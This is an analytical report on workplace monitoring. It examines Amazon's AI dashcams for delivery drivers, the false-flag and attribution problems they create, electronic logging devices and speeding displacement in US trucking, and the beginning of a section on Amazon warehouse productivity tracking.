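Amazon spokesperson Alexandra Miller replied in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* that contractors decide whether to offer incentives for safe driving and that base pay never changes. Her account and the drivers' can both be true, because Amazon sets what flags cost the contractor, and the contractor decides how much of that cost to pass on to drivers. The cost can therefore reach drivers without anyone at Amazon punishing them. Whether Amazon is also legally the drivers' employer is a separate dispute.

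Penalties can go beyond a lost bonus. In *Workers need to organize for a mass general strike* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), a part-time driver in Massachusetts said he had been "docked" because the camera saw him singing, and that drivers with too many violations are taken off the road. This is one driver's account, given to an outlet that campaigns against Amazon, but *Amazon's DSP model faces scrutiny due to workers' rights concerns* (Eidelson, 2026) describes a similar flow of information. Drawing on thousands of pages of records that Amazon gave the US government, it reports that Amazon shows each contractor which of the contractor's drivers Amazon rates worst.

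Hera's *Amazon DSP Performance Tracking Software* advertises a product that imports the weekly scorecard and the Netradyne files, ranks the drivers, texts them feedback, and suggests formal write-ups when they seem necessary. The manager chooses how severe the write-up is, can attach supporting files, and sends it to the driver for a digital signature. The product description doesn't mention any requirement to watch the clip first. The signature also makes it look as if the driver accepted the flag, even if they dispute it.

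### Appeals and Amazon's figures

Contractors can dispute a flag through an online portal. Amazon told Vice that its employees manually review every event a contractor appeals, and it told the Washington Examiner that a successful appeal takes the event off the contractor's scorecard. Some appeals may well succeed, but four drivers and a contractor told Vice that in most circumstances an appeal wasn't possible. The contractor in Washington state thought appeals were futile because there were so many flags to review and Amazon was unlikely to overturn them.

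Drivers depend on their contractor to appeal a flag. One driver in Oklahoma said that managers at his company wouldn't bother "unless you have clear evidence already", but the best evidence is usually the clip, which the company holds. The contractor has some reason to help, because it loses money on a wrong flag too. Amazon decides the appeal, and it saves money when a contractor misses the bonus. That doesn't show that Amazon decides unfairly. Figures on how many appeals succeed would help show whether it does, but Amazon gave none in these replies.

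Amazon also argues that the cameras work. In 2021, it reported that accidents had fallen by 48%, sign and signal violations by 77% and distracted driving by 75%. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) reports that Amazon told Fortune in 2023 that the collision rate had fallen by 35%. A fall of that size would spare many people an injury, and warnings about phones and seat belts probably have some effect. But in these statements Amazon doesn't describe the comparison behind the figures, which didn't come from a controlled trial.

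The drops in violations are harder to interpret than the drops in crashes, because the violations are counted by the cameras. Drivers told Vice that they had started stopping twice at junctions, once at the stop sign to avoid a flag and again where they could see the traffic. Others covered the lens with stickers. Both tactics prevent flags, but stopping twice may be slightly safer, slightly more dangerous or neither.

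### The system in 2026

Amazon still uses the cameras. In testimony to the New York City Council, it described a system that alerts drivers to unsafe behaviour and notifies contractors, who can then coach the drivers. The company was opposing a bill that would prohibit its contracts with delivery companies in the city. It said the rate of serious crashes there had improved by 35.7% from 2024 to 2025, partly thanks to this technology. But Amazon had already been fitting cameras for three years by 2024, so their arrival can't explain the improvement. Better coaching or something unrelated to the cameras might explain it.

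Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, puts the number of Amazon's American delivery drivers at a quarter of a million and sees the cameras as a tool for labour discipline. Amazon also plans to give drivers smart glasses that show directions and scan packages. Jacobin reports, citing a Reddit post by drivers, that some contractors have started training with them. According to the same article, the glasses switch on when the van is parked, which is when the van cameras' usual flags stop.

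In June 2026, Netradyne moved towards automating what happens after a flag by launching AI agents that handle coaching, incident response and reporting (FleetOwner, *Netradyne unveils AI platform to improve fleet safety and operations*, 2026). The company described the change as a move to "systems that actively drive what should happen next" (Lockridge, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*, 2026). This could help drivers if the agents check the context of each clip, which a busy dispatcher might not do. The agents could also send more coaching messages based on flags that nobody has checked.

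### Why most flags can be wrong even when the software is good

How often flags are wrong depends on the software and on how rare unsafe driving is. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software checks 1,000 moments in a shift, and the driver does something unsafe in 10 of them. If it detects 95% of the unsafe moments and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, it produces 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct flags and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 wrong ones. Only 9.5 of the 29.3 flags, or about a third, are correct, because there are so many more safe moments than unsafe ones.

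The share also depends on how often the driver does something unsafe. The table applies the same hypothetical software to drivers who do so in 2, 10 or 40 of their 1,000 moments.

| Driver (invented figures) | Right flags | Wrong flags | All flags | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unsafe moments | 1.9 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 9% |
| 10 unsafe moments | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 | 32% |
| 40 unsafe moments | 38.0 | 19.2 | 57.2 | 66% |

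More than nine in ten of the safest driver's flags are wrong, so that driver has the best reason to complain. The middle driver does five times as many unsafe things but gets only about a third more flags, so a weekly total makes the two look similar. A total can still identify the worst driver. This matches an example in Transport Topics' *How AI Is Unlocking New Value From Onboard Cameras*, in which a small fleet's system showed that one driver had more than 200 alerts for following too closely. Managers talked to the driver, and there was one more incident afterwards.

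Real systems produce far fewer flags than this example. If Amazon's contractors could keep following-distance flags under five per 100 trips, the software can't have been producing 20 wrong flags of that type per shift. But the share of flags that are wrong still depends on how the false-alarm rate compares with the rate of unsafe driving, and it can be large even when both rates are tiny.

Netradyne's *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs* advertises alerts that are about 99% accurate. This could mean that 99 out of 100 alerts are right, in which case false alerts are a minor problem. It could also mean that the software detects 99% of unsafe moments and clears 99% of safe ones. In that case, the invented driver with 10 unsafe moments and 990 safe ones would get, on average, 9.9 correct flags and 9.9 wrong ones, so half the flags would be wrong. A fleet manager who sees "99%" will probably assume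 the first meaning.

Better software, human checking and better camera placement can reduce these mistakes. Motive, a rival camera maker, told Transport Topics that more than 400 people review and label its cameras' videos, partly to train its software. Netradyne's chief technology officer, David Julian, said that a sensor placed lower and closer to the driver can better distinguish closed eyes from eyes looking down.

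### A short gap that another driver created

A driver in Los Angeles told Vice that cars regularly cut in front of his van when he was about to turn right, and that the camera then warned him to keep his distance. Drivers elsewhere reported the same thing.

Suppose a van is travelling at 40 miles an hour and a car pulls in 25 feet ahead. The van covers about 59 feet a second, so the gap is 0.43 seconds, well under Amazon's threshold. The software measures this dangerous gap correctly, but the van driver didn't create it and can't restore a safe distance instantly. A more accurate sensor might change the figure slightly, but it wouldn't show who closed the gap. To avoid blaming the van driver, the software would have to record which vehicle closed the gap, or wait a few seconds to see whether the van driver opened it again.

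This is an error of attribution, and it needs a different remedy from an error of detection. The cases drivers described to Vice, together with the beard case described on TikTok and reported by Royle, include both kinds of error.

| What the driver did | What the software recorded | Would better detection fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drove along a dirt road with no stop sign | A missed stop sign | Yes |
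| Passed a yield sign | A missed stop sign | Yes |
| Scratched his beard | Using a phone | Yes |
| Looked in a side mirror before changing lanes | Distraction | Only if it can tell where the driver is looking |
| Stopped beyond the sign to see round a bush | A missed stop sign | No, because the rule ignores the bush |
| Drove behind a car that had just cut in | Following too closely | No, because the gap is real |

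Netradyne's scoring partly solves the last problem. According to Work Truck, a trade magazine, Netradyne's software gives credit when a driver slows down to restore a safe distance. But the following-distance rate on Amazon's 2021 scorecard was the number of events divided by the number of trips, so a driver who braked gently to let the car in and a driver who stayed on its bumper could each add one event to the contractor's count. Work Truck also mentions a feature that lets drivers dispute events. This matters more for attribution than for detection, since the driver often knows something about the cause that wasn't measured.

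### Two careful drivers on different routes

Even with perfect detection, a careful driver can get a worse score than an equally careful colleague. In another invented example, two drivers have identical habits, but one works in a quiet suburb, where other cars cut in twice a shift, and the other in a dense city, where they cut in 20 times. For both, one cut-in in every 100 leaves a gap under 0.6 seconds and produces a flag. Over 100 shifts, the suburban driver gets 2 flags from 200 cut-ins, and the city driver gets 20 from 2,000.

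With a limit of five flags per 100 trips, a contractor whose routes were all like the first would easily earn the top rating, while one whose routes were all like the second would have four times as many flags as the limit allows. Amazon divided flags by trips, which adjusts for how much a driver works but not for exposure, meaning how often they meet a situation that can produce a flag. Dividing by cut-ins instead would give both drivers one flag per 100. The city driver could leave a longer gap, but in heavy traffic that also gives other cars more room to pull in.

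Seat belts raise the same issue, because drivers may buckle and unbuckle dozens of times in one neighbourhood, and each delivery is another chance to forget. The Massachusetts driver told the World Socialist Web Site that faster drivers have to take over stops from colleagues who fall behind, which can turn a route of 170 stops into one of 190. The extra stops give the faster driver almost 12% more chances to get a seat-belt flag.

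FleetOwner's *Netradyne identifies midday peak in severe driving alerts to improve fleet safety* (2026) reports that severe alerts in American fleets peaked between 2:20 and 2:30 in the afternoon, and that nearly 90% occurred from Monday to Friday. Tired drivers could explain the afternoon peak, but so could more vehicles on the road. Separating the two would require dividing the alerts by the hours or miles driven at that time of day.

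The city driver faces more danger, so a high number of flags is useful information about the route. Someone could use it to change the order of deliveries or avoid a difficult junction. But when the flags count against the driver each week, the driver is blamed for traffic. Accounts differ on who could change the route. Amazon told the New York City Council that contractors make their own decisions about route assignments, while the Massachusetts driver said that Amazon makes all the decisions.

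LMDmax sells monitoring to Amazon's contractors, yet it blames some violations on how those contractors organise the work. Its *How to Improve Your Amazon DSP Scorecard* argues that late dispatch and overloaded routes make drivers rush, and that rushing produces safety flags. If the same issue comes up three times, LMDmax attributes it to the system rather than the driver. The company also sells dispatch tools, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. It offers no data, but the explanation is plausible, and a contractor could check it by comparing flags on days when the vans left late with flags on other days.

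### How a clip can mislead the person who reviews it

A human reviewer should catch many of these errors. For Amazon's drivers, the first reviewer is usually someone at the contractor's desk in the warehouse. In 2023, Vice described a leaked recording that shows a reviewer's screen, on which the software has drawn a bright green box around the driver. Psychologists have tested how the presentation of a video affects judgements of the people in it, mostly with police and courtroom material.

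The American psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter studied camera angles in filmed confessions. In *Videotaped Confessions* (1986), he and Audrey Irvine recorded the same staged interrogation from different positions, showing mainly the suspect, mainly the detective, or both equally. Viewers who saw mainly the suspect judged the confession least coerced, and those who saw mainly the detective judged it most coerced. Lassiter later found the same tendency in judges and police officers, despite their professional experience.

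*Body Camera Footage Leads to Lower Judgments of Intent than Dash Camera Footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 participants. People watched the same incident filmed by either a police officer's body camera or a police car's dashboard camera. They judged the officer's actions less intentional in the body-camera footage, partly because it showed less of the officer.

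A police dashcam shows the officer from outside, so its closest equivalent in a van is the camera that films the driver. The van's road camera is more like a body camera, because it shows roughly what the driver saw. If the finding carries over, a reviewer who sees only the cab footage will judge the driver more harshly than one who sees the road, and the green box may make this worse.

Playback speed can also affect how viewers judge intent. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a real murder, or broadcast footage of violent contact in American football, at normal speed or slowed down. In four experiments with 1,610 participants, slow motion could make the action look more intentional, partly because viewers felt the person had more time to act. In four more, with 2,737 participants, watching both versions reduced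 the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Fleet reviewers usually judge whether a driver was careless and seldom need to decide whether the driver meant to do something. None of these experiments measured judgments of carelessness directly. The slow-motion result probably applies best to fleet review, because the impression that someone had more time is also relevant to judging whether a driver could have braked. A reviewer who steps through a near miss frame by frame may overestimate how long the driver had to react.

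Knowing how an event ended also changes how people judge it. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) described a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Among people who judged the decision before any flood, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Among those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent for not taking it.

Specialists also judge the same care more harshly when the harm is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The proportion of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. That is a large effect among people judging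 their own profession, and the study is probably the closest match to a safety manager reviewing a crash.

Most flags don't involve a crash, so this bias should affect a small number of serious cases rather than the weekly score. But a label may have a similar effect, because a reviewer who opens a clip marked "distracted driving" may look for signs that confirm the label. The experiments above didn't test this, but a contractor could by giving two reviewers the same clips and showing the labels to only one of them.

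### Footage that clears drivers

Cameras also protect drivers, especially after crashes. Boyle Transportation and Skelton USA, two linked trucking firms with about 300 drivers, fit their trucks with a camera facing the road and one on each side. Michael Lasko, who is in charge of safety there, told Transport Topics that most of their accidents happen along the side of the truck, typically when a car drifts into it. Without video, it would be the truck driver's word against the motorist's. Lasko said drivers now expect employers to provide this protection. In another case, video of a vehicle hitting a truck helped the police establish that the vehicle was stolen.

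Video can also move blame away from a driver by correcting an official record. The US agency that regulates trucking safety runs a programme that reviews crashes and marks those the truck driver couldn't have prevented. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* explains that since 2024, a catch-all category has let companies use video to get such crashes out of their federal safety scores.

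This evidence comes mainly from executives describing cases that went well, and they don't report how often video counted against the driver. Companies also have a strong incentive to submit footage that clears the driver, since a crash that wasn't the driver's fault usually wasn't the company's either. They have less incentive to clear a driver of an ordinary flag about a mirror or a radio, which brings little benefit and takes up a manager's time.

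The footage that clears a driver also usually comes from a different camera than the one that films the driver's face. Road and side cameras can show a car drifting into a truck, so a company that wanted only this protection could leave out the cab camera. UPS took a similar approach in its early trials. It told the Washington Examiner that it was testing outward-facing cameras along with cab sensors that sounded an alert but did not record video or audio. A cab camera can still help, for example by showing that a driver was watching the road when another car hit the van.

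The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, found in 2023 that some companies avoided driver-facing cameras because they feared the footage would magnify drivers' negligence. In 2026, it was recruiting fleets for a study comparing safety before and after installation. Sentry, an insurer that uses camera data, told Transport Topics that it was getting closer to reliably linking particular driving behaviours to the likelihood of an accident, but wasn't "quite there yet". Since an insurer with a financial interest in finding that link has not yet established it, a contractor should be cautious about treating a few flags as proof that a driver is dangerous.

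### What a clip can settle between a manager and a driver

The best case for reviewing clips with drivers comes from Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior*. They interviewed 25 trucking managers and followed up with some drivers. Managers found that video ended arguments about what had happened, so they and the driver could discuss what to do next time. That seems right for many disputes. A driver who remembers stopping at a sign may accept footage of the truck rolling through, and a manager who doubts that a car cut in front of the driver may see it on the video.

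*When Safety Technologies Backfire and How Managers Can Prevent It*, a summary Supply Chain Now produced with the journal that published the study, describes how the more successful managers handle camera flags. They ask the driver what happened before comparing that account with the clip, and they admit when the software was wrong. Asking first gives the driver a chance to mention a bush, a mirror or a late start, which a manager who begins with the clip may never hear about. Where managers used the cameras mainly for control, drivers covered them or ignored the alerts.

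But most of this evidence comes from managers, who can easily mistake a driver who has stopped arguing for one who agrees. An Amazon contractor's driver who gets what the Oklahoma driver called "an ass chewing" over the phone may also say nothing. The study doesn't measure how often drivers thought the review was fair, or how often a manager withdrew a flag after hearing the driver's side. Those figures would show whether drivers stopped arguing because of the clip or because of the manager's authority.

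## Electronic logs and the pressures that lead truckers to break the rules

Since December 2017, truckers in the United States have worked under a much simpler monitor than a dashcam, the electronic logging device. The California Highway Patrol defines it as a device that synchronises with the engine to record driving time automatically. The basic device has no camera or AI, and drivers can't easily alter its record. The government made nearly the whole industry adopt it on a known date, when many of the largest companies had already been using it for years, so researchers could compare the carriers that had to change with those that didn't. The injury and crash figures for ConstructAI and Amazon's vans came without any such comparison.

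The device enforces the federal hours-of-service rules, which are meant to keep tired drivers off the road. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes. A trucker may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and then needs 10 hours off. Time spent waiting at a warehouse normally counts toward the 14 hours.

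Inspectors check the logs at weigh stations and on the roadside. When logs were on paper, a driver who had been on the road too long could write down a later start. Congress ordered the switch to electronic logs in 2012, and in 2015 the Department of Transportation forecast that the switch would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Light enforcement began on December 18, 2017, and strict enforcement on April 1, 2018.

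### Karen Levy's argument about pay and waiting

Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, interviewed truckers at length for her book *Data Driven*. Her case against the mandate starts with how truckers are paid. Carriers pay most long-distance drivers by the mile, so a driver earns nothing extra while the truck stands still. Shippers often pay nothing for the driver's time, so they have little reason to load or unload quickly. Waiting still counts toward the 14 hours, which leaves fewer hours for paid miles. Drivers therefore have a financial reason to drive longer than the rules allow. The device makes violations harder to hide, but it doesn't change how drivers are paid or how long they wait.

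A hypothetical driver earns 60 cents a mile, averages 55 miles an hour and starts work at 6 a.m., so the 14-hour window for driving ends at 8 p.m. Without delays, the driver can cover 605 miles in the 11 hours of driving allowed and earn $363. If a warehouse keeps the driver waiting for five hours, only nine hours are left for driving, and the pay falls to $297. With a paper log, the driver could have falsely recorded an 8 a.m. start and driven the full 11 hours. With an electronic log, the driver can still earn the missing $66 by covering the 605 miles in nine hours, at an average of 67 miles an hour.

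Levy concludes that the mandate misplaced the blame. She told Overdrive, a magazine for truckers, that the mandate assumes "the problem in trucking is that people are breaking the rules", when the trouble is that people have an incentive to work themselves to death. In her book, quoted in *'Data Driven' Review* (Levinson, 2023), she writes that the mandate treated drivers, the least powerful people in the industry, as "untrustworthy liars who needed to be better policed". This is a downward shift in the sense used here, because drivers control neither the rate per mile nor the queue at the dock.

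It is easier to show that truckers often have to wait than that pay explains most of their rule-breaking. *Why Truck Detention Keeps Costing Fleets Time and Money* (Roberts, 2026) cites a 2024 study by the trucking industry's research institute, which found that delays affect nearly 40% of truckload stops and cost the industry more than $15 billion a year. Levy told Truckers News that many drivers name waiting and low pay as the industry's real problems (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*). Pay may not be the main reason drivers exceed the hours limit, because they might also do so to get home or to reach somewhere to park.

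Levy's argument doesn't refute the case for electronic logs. A log that nobody can fake protects drivers whose bosses want illegal trips, and honest carriers whose competitors cheat to deliver faster. If every carrier loses the illegal hours at once, freight rates might rise and shippers would bear some of the cost. Levy accepts that the devices could be part of a healthier industry if other economic reforms came with them. Levinson objects that she leaves out how heavily taxpayers subsidise trucking. Heavy trucks do far more damage to roads than their fuel taxes cover, which makes shipping by truck artificially cheap and adds to the hours people spend driving.

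Levy also thinks that the mandate made it easier for employers to add much more monitoring. In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, she compares it to a law requiring every worker to own a phone that makes calls, since almost any phone on sale does much more. Carriers that had to buy a logging device often bought it as part of a fleet management system that also tracks speed, fuel use and route, and some add cameras that watch the driver's eyelids. Levy, who watched dispatchers at work, reports that a dispatcher with the log data on a screen and the Weather Channel on television may overrule a trucker who thinks the road is too dangerous. She says regulators knew that many firms would buy the fuller systems and counted on this in some of their cost-benefit calculations. She suggests that the law could require sellers to separate the logging function from the other monitoring.

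### What happened when small carriers got the devices

The best evidence on the mandate comes from *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), which uses records of about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 1, 2018. It compares the change at small carriers with the change at a control group of eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the mandate, so any extra change at the small carriers is probably due to the devices.

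Hours violations fell quickly. Supply Chain Dive reports that inspectors found violations in 6% of inspections before the mandate, 3.8% during light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement. The table shows more detailed figures from the three researchers' EHS Today article, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019). The unsafe driving and crash rows compare roughly January to August of 2017 and 2018.

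| Measure | One-truck firms | Firms with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | 10.6%, then 8.0%, then 6.0% | Fell | Hardly changed, already very low |
| Unsafe driving violations per week | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes per week | Up 11.6% | Up by about as much | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

Unsafe driving includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Weekly violations at one-truck firms rose about 43%, from 248 to 356, but this overstates the devices' effect because violations at large carriers also rose, by 6.5%. One-truck firms had about 35% more violations than if theirs had risen at the large carriers' rate. A University of Arkansas summary of the published study gives an increase of 26%. The size of the estimate depends on the method.

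The evidence on crashes is less certain. In the 2019 working paper *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Scott and colleagues found no evidence that crashes decreased. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers and may have increased. A good year for freight could produce the same pattern, because one-truck firms that took on more work in 2018 would have had more crashes without driving any worse. The researchers adjusted for this with an index of freight shipments and registration data on new carriers, but neither measures how many miles the small firms drove.

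The study also can't rule out the reduction in crashes that the government had promised. Federal files record well over 100,000 truck crashes a year, so a reduction of 1,844 would be less than 2% of the total. Even if the whole reduction came from small carriers, it would be hard to detect beside a swing of 11.6%. The data end five months into strict enforcement, and trucks with engines from before 2000 are exempt from the mandate, so some small carriers may have avoided it by using old trucks. The evidence supports the conclusion that the devices did not greatly reduce crashes in the first year, but it does not show that they made the roads more dangerous.

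### Why better logs may not mean fewer crashes

The simplest explanation is that the device measures hours, while the danger is tiredness. A driver can take the full 10 hours off and sleep badly in a noisy truck stop, while another who is wide awake in the twelfth hour of driving will be logged as breaking the rule. Hours and tiredness are related, which is why the rule exists, but a driver with a perfect log may still be too tired to drive safely.

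Fatigue is also only one cause of crashes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 truck crashes involve a tired driver, the top of the Congressional Research Service's range, and that the devices prevent a quarter of these, or five crashes. If drivers speed to make up for lost time, an increase of a little over 6% in the other 80 crashes would cancel the gain.

Scott and colleagues think that when the government began monitoring hours more closely, drivers under pressure to earn responded by speeding more, an offence the basic device doesn't check. They call this offence displacement, a term from criminology for what happens when police watch one street and some of the crime moves to the next. "Speeding tickets went up for the smaller guys", Scott told FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, attributing the increase to lost productivity. The university's summary adds that research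 links fatal crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue, so drivers may have swapped a less dangerous offence for a more dangerous one.

The clock can also discourage a tired driver from stopping, because an afternoon nap uses up part of the 14 hours and may mean fewer paid miles that evening. In an industry survey that Levy cites, 78% of drivers said that since the mandate they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop. The survey wasn't representative, and drivers who dislike the devices were probably more willing to answer it.

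This explanation depends on Levy's point about pay. A salaried driver who loses two hours waiting at a warehouse has no reason to drive 67 miles an hour to make up the time. Scott and colleagues didn't observe how each driver was paid, so they couldn't compare salaried drivers with those paid by the mile. That comparison would be the most direct test of the explanation, and carriers could run it with data they already have.

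### Evidence on the other side

Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, compared speeding violations across the whole industry in the eight months before strict enforcement and the eight months after it. He found the opposite trend, telling CCJ, a trade magazine, that violations had gone down, "and it's dramatic". He said this was because carriers often adopt the logs as part of a system that reports a truck's speed to the office, and drivers who know this slow down. Bryan did not dispute the crash findings.

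Part of the disagreement may come from the dates. The first eight months in Bryan's comparison include more than three in which the mandate was already in force, so it shows the effect of strict enforcement more than the effect of the devices. Bryan also compared a period that included winter with one that included summer, whereas Scott and colleagues compared the same months in two years. An industry-wide total also gives most weight to the companies with the most trucks. But Scott and colleagues reported more speeding in fleets of every size once enforcement became strict, so one of the two is probably wrong about large fleets.

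If Bryan is right, monitoring more things prevents displacement, since a driver whose speed is on the dispatcher's screen can't make up time by speeding. The foundation of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, warned in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* that safety advocates might use the study to argue for speed limiters on trucks. Each new device would remove one way for drivers to cope with delays, which would still cost them money.

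The university's summary mentions studies in other workplaces in which monitoring improved the behaviour it measured and had good side effects on other behaviour. It describes the trucking result as one of the few that show harm.

The Department of Transportation presented the mandate as a way to prevent crashes and gave a numerical estimate of that benefit, but defenders say critics are wrong to judge it by that standard. Heller and Sanner argue in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, written for the Truckload Carriers Association, that the devices do their job of making drivers follow the hours rules. They also argue, with some justification, that any fault lies in those rules.

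Later official figures haven't settled whether electronic logs have made trucking safer. The transport department told Congress that hours violations had fallen but that it could not yet assess the effect on safety, because of what FreightWaves' *DOT* calls "confounding factors". The pandemic alone changed traffic so much that a simple comparison of years is not very informative. For the same reason, Levy's remark that deaths in truck crashes reached a thirty-year high after the mandate is weak evidence about the mandate's effect. Land Line's *ELDs increased compliance, but what about safety?* (2023) cites the department's finding that only 0.77% of driver inspections in December 2021 found an hours violation.

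### Violations that inspectors can't see

A low rate of violations at inspections can mean that drivers obey the rules or that inspectors no longer catch those who break them. Levy found some support for the second explanation. Officers used to take a paper logbook through the window, read it away from the driver and check it against truck-stop receipts. With electronic logs, they often had to climb into the cab and go through the record with the driver beside them. She reports that they made fewer and less effective inspections as a result.

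Cheating now also happens through the logging software. On November 12, 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking safety, took 133 devices off its approved list, the most it has ever removed at once. According to *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026), the agency alleges that some providers let carriers call a support line to have driving time erased and rest periods invented while the truck was still moving, and that others uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

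In the support-line cases, the carrier could call to change the log. A driver at such a company may be working illegal hours on the boss's orders and still have a clean record. After a crash, the log would make it look as though a rested driver had made a mistake. So the monitor can hide the employer's part in an accident even though it was built to expose violations.

Carriers that tamper with their electronic logs do seem to be more dangerous. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, whose members carry out roadside inspections, compared carriers using results from its annual inspection campaign. It linked tampering to a crash rate nearly 56% higher (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*). Inspectors also ordered more of these carriers' drivers or trucks off the road (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out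 of Service Rates*). This is a correlation, and long hours may explain only part of the difference, because a company that fakes its logs probably neglects other things too, such as brakes or training. It is still some evidence that hours matter.

### What the National Academies could measure

If pay leads drivers to break the rules, carriers that pay better should have fewer violations and crashes. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) could not show this, because no public data exist on how each carrier pays its drivers. Even with such data, the effect of pay would be hard to isolate, because companies that pay differently also haul different freight on different routes. The law requires carriers to record when each driver is at the wheel, but not the pay scheme that may explain those hours.

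The analysis followed 1,365 large carriers, with about 615,000 trucks between them, from 2009 to 2022, and estimated how much of the variation in violations and crashes came from lasting differences between companies. These differences accounted for more than half of the variation in all six measures, and more than 70% in every measure except hours violations. Carriers with high crash rates tended to keep them, yet the report puts yearly driver turnover at large truckload carriers, which haul full loads for one customer, at around 90%. If a company's drivers keep leaving and its crash rate stays the same, it probably has a problem that isn't in the drivers. The company may always send them on dangerous routes or always hire the same sort of driver, but those are also its decisions.

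The same analysis shows that hours violations track crashes only loosely. Carriers that relied entirely on leased owner-operators, drivers who bring their own trucks, had 32% more hours violations and 27% more maintenance violations than carriers with only employees. They also had about 5% fewer injury crashes and 7% fewer crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The owner-operators may have more experience, which the analysis could not take into account. But a regulator who ranked the two groups by hours violations would have rated the one with fewer injury crashes as more dangerous.

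Larger carriers did better on every measure, and a doubling in size was associated with 14% fewer unsafe driving violations per truck. However, all the carriers in the sample were large, so these results provide little evidence about the one-truck firms that the mandate affected most.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent policy debate concerns the devices. Manufacturers still certify their own products, though the American Trucking Associations, a lobby in which large carriers are prominent, proposed independent certification in November 2026 (Lockridge, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*, 2026). The lobby also urges the transport department to keep the device mandate, while the owner-operators' association argues that the mandate costs more than it is worth (FreightWaves, *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*). Large carriers already had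 the devices, so the mandate cost them little and removed an advantage their smaller competitors had. A bill that two Republicans introduced in the House in June 2026 would stop dispatchers based abroad from editing drivers' logs (Overdrive, *New legislation takes a crack at ELD tampering*, 2026).

These measures mostly put duties on device makers and carriers, which shifts responsibility upward from drivers. The existing federal rule against coercing drivers into breaking safety rules does the same, and Heller (2026) says in *The high cost of driver coercion* that the industry should take it seriously. But the rule is limited to threats, so it applies when a dispatcher threatens to take away a driver's loads but not when a pay scheme makes legal driving unprofitable.

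Two pilot programmes that the federal agency launched in September 2025 address waiting time more directly. One would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock. The other would let them split their 10 hours off into two periods of their choice, as long as one includes at least five consecutive hours in the truck's sleeping berth. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) reports that the agency tried out the second with nine drivers from three carriers between April and June 2026, mainly to test its procedures, and plans to launch both fully in 2027.

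The pause would let the invented driver with the five-hour wait drive all 11 hours and earn the $363 again, but the day would end at 10 p.m., 16 hours after setting off. That might be safer than racing to beat the clock if the driver slept in the berth during the wait. A driver who spent the wait inching forward in a queue would end the day more tired than under the current rules. The pilot therefore needs to record what drivers do during the pause as well as how long it lasts.

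A pause gives the warehouse no reason to hurry, since it still pays nothing for the five hours. Shippers would have a reason if they had to pay a fee for long waits that was passed on to the driver, but neither pilot includes one. In September 2026, the industry's research institute began studying the costs and benefits of the hours and logging rules. FleetOwner's *ATRI launches research framework for trucking regulatory costs and benefits* (2026) says the institute is asking people in the industry which provisions they would change.

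## Whether the pace of work or the worker explains warehouse injuries

Unlike trucking companies, which don't control the queues that delay their drivers, warehouse employers set the pace of work, measure whether each person keeps up, and record the cause when somebody gets hurt. The most detailed account of this is the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), about Amazon's warehouses in the United States. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation launched by the chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders.

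### How Amazon tracks rate and idle time

Most entry-level warehouse workers stow goods on shelves, pick them for orders or pack them. In warehouses with robots, the robots carry tall shelving containers to the worker's station one after another. Workers scan the items they handle, which creates a record of each person's work.

The *rate* is the number of items a worker handles in an hour. Workers told the committee that they had to stow as many as 350 items an hour or pick as many as 450. Those sealing small parcels had to do 600, or one every six seconds. *Takt time* is the number of seconds between one scan and the next. One worker has a timer on his screen that restarts with every scan. He must average 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including time spent stretching or in the toilet.

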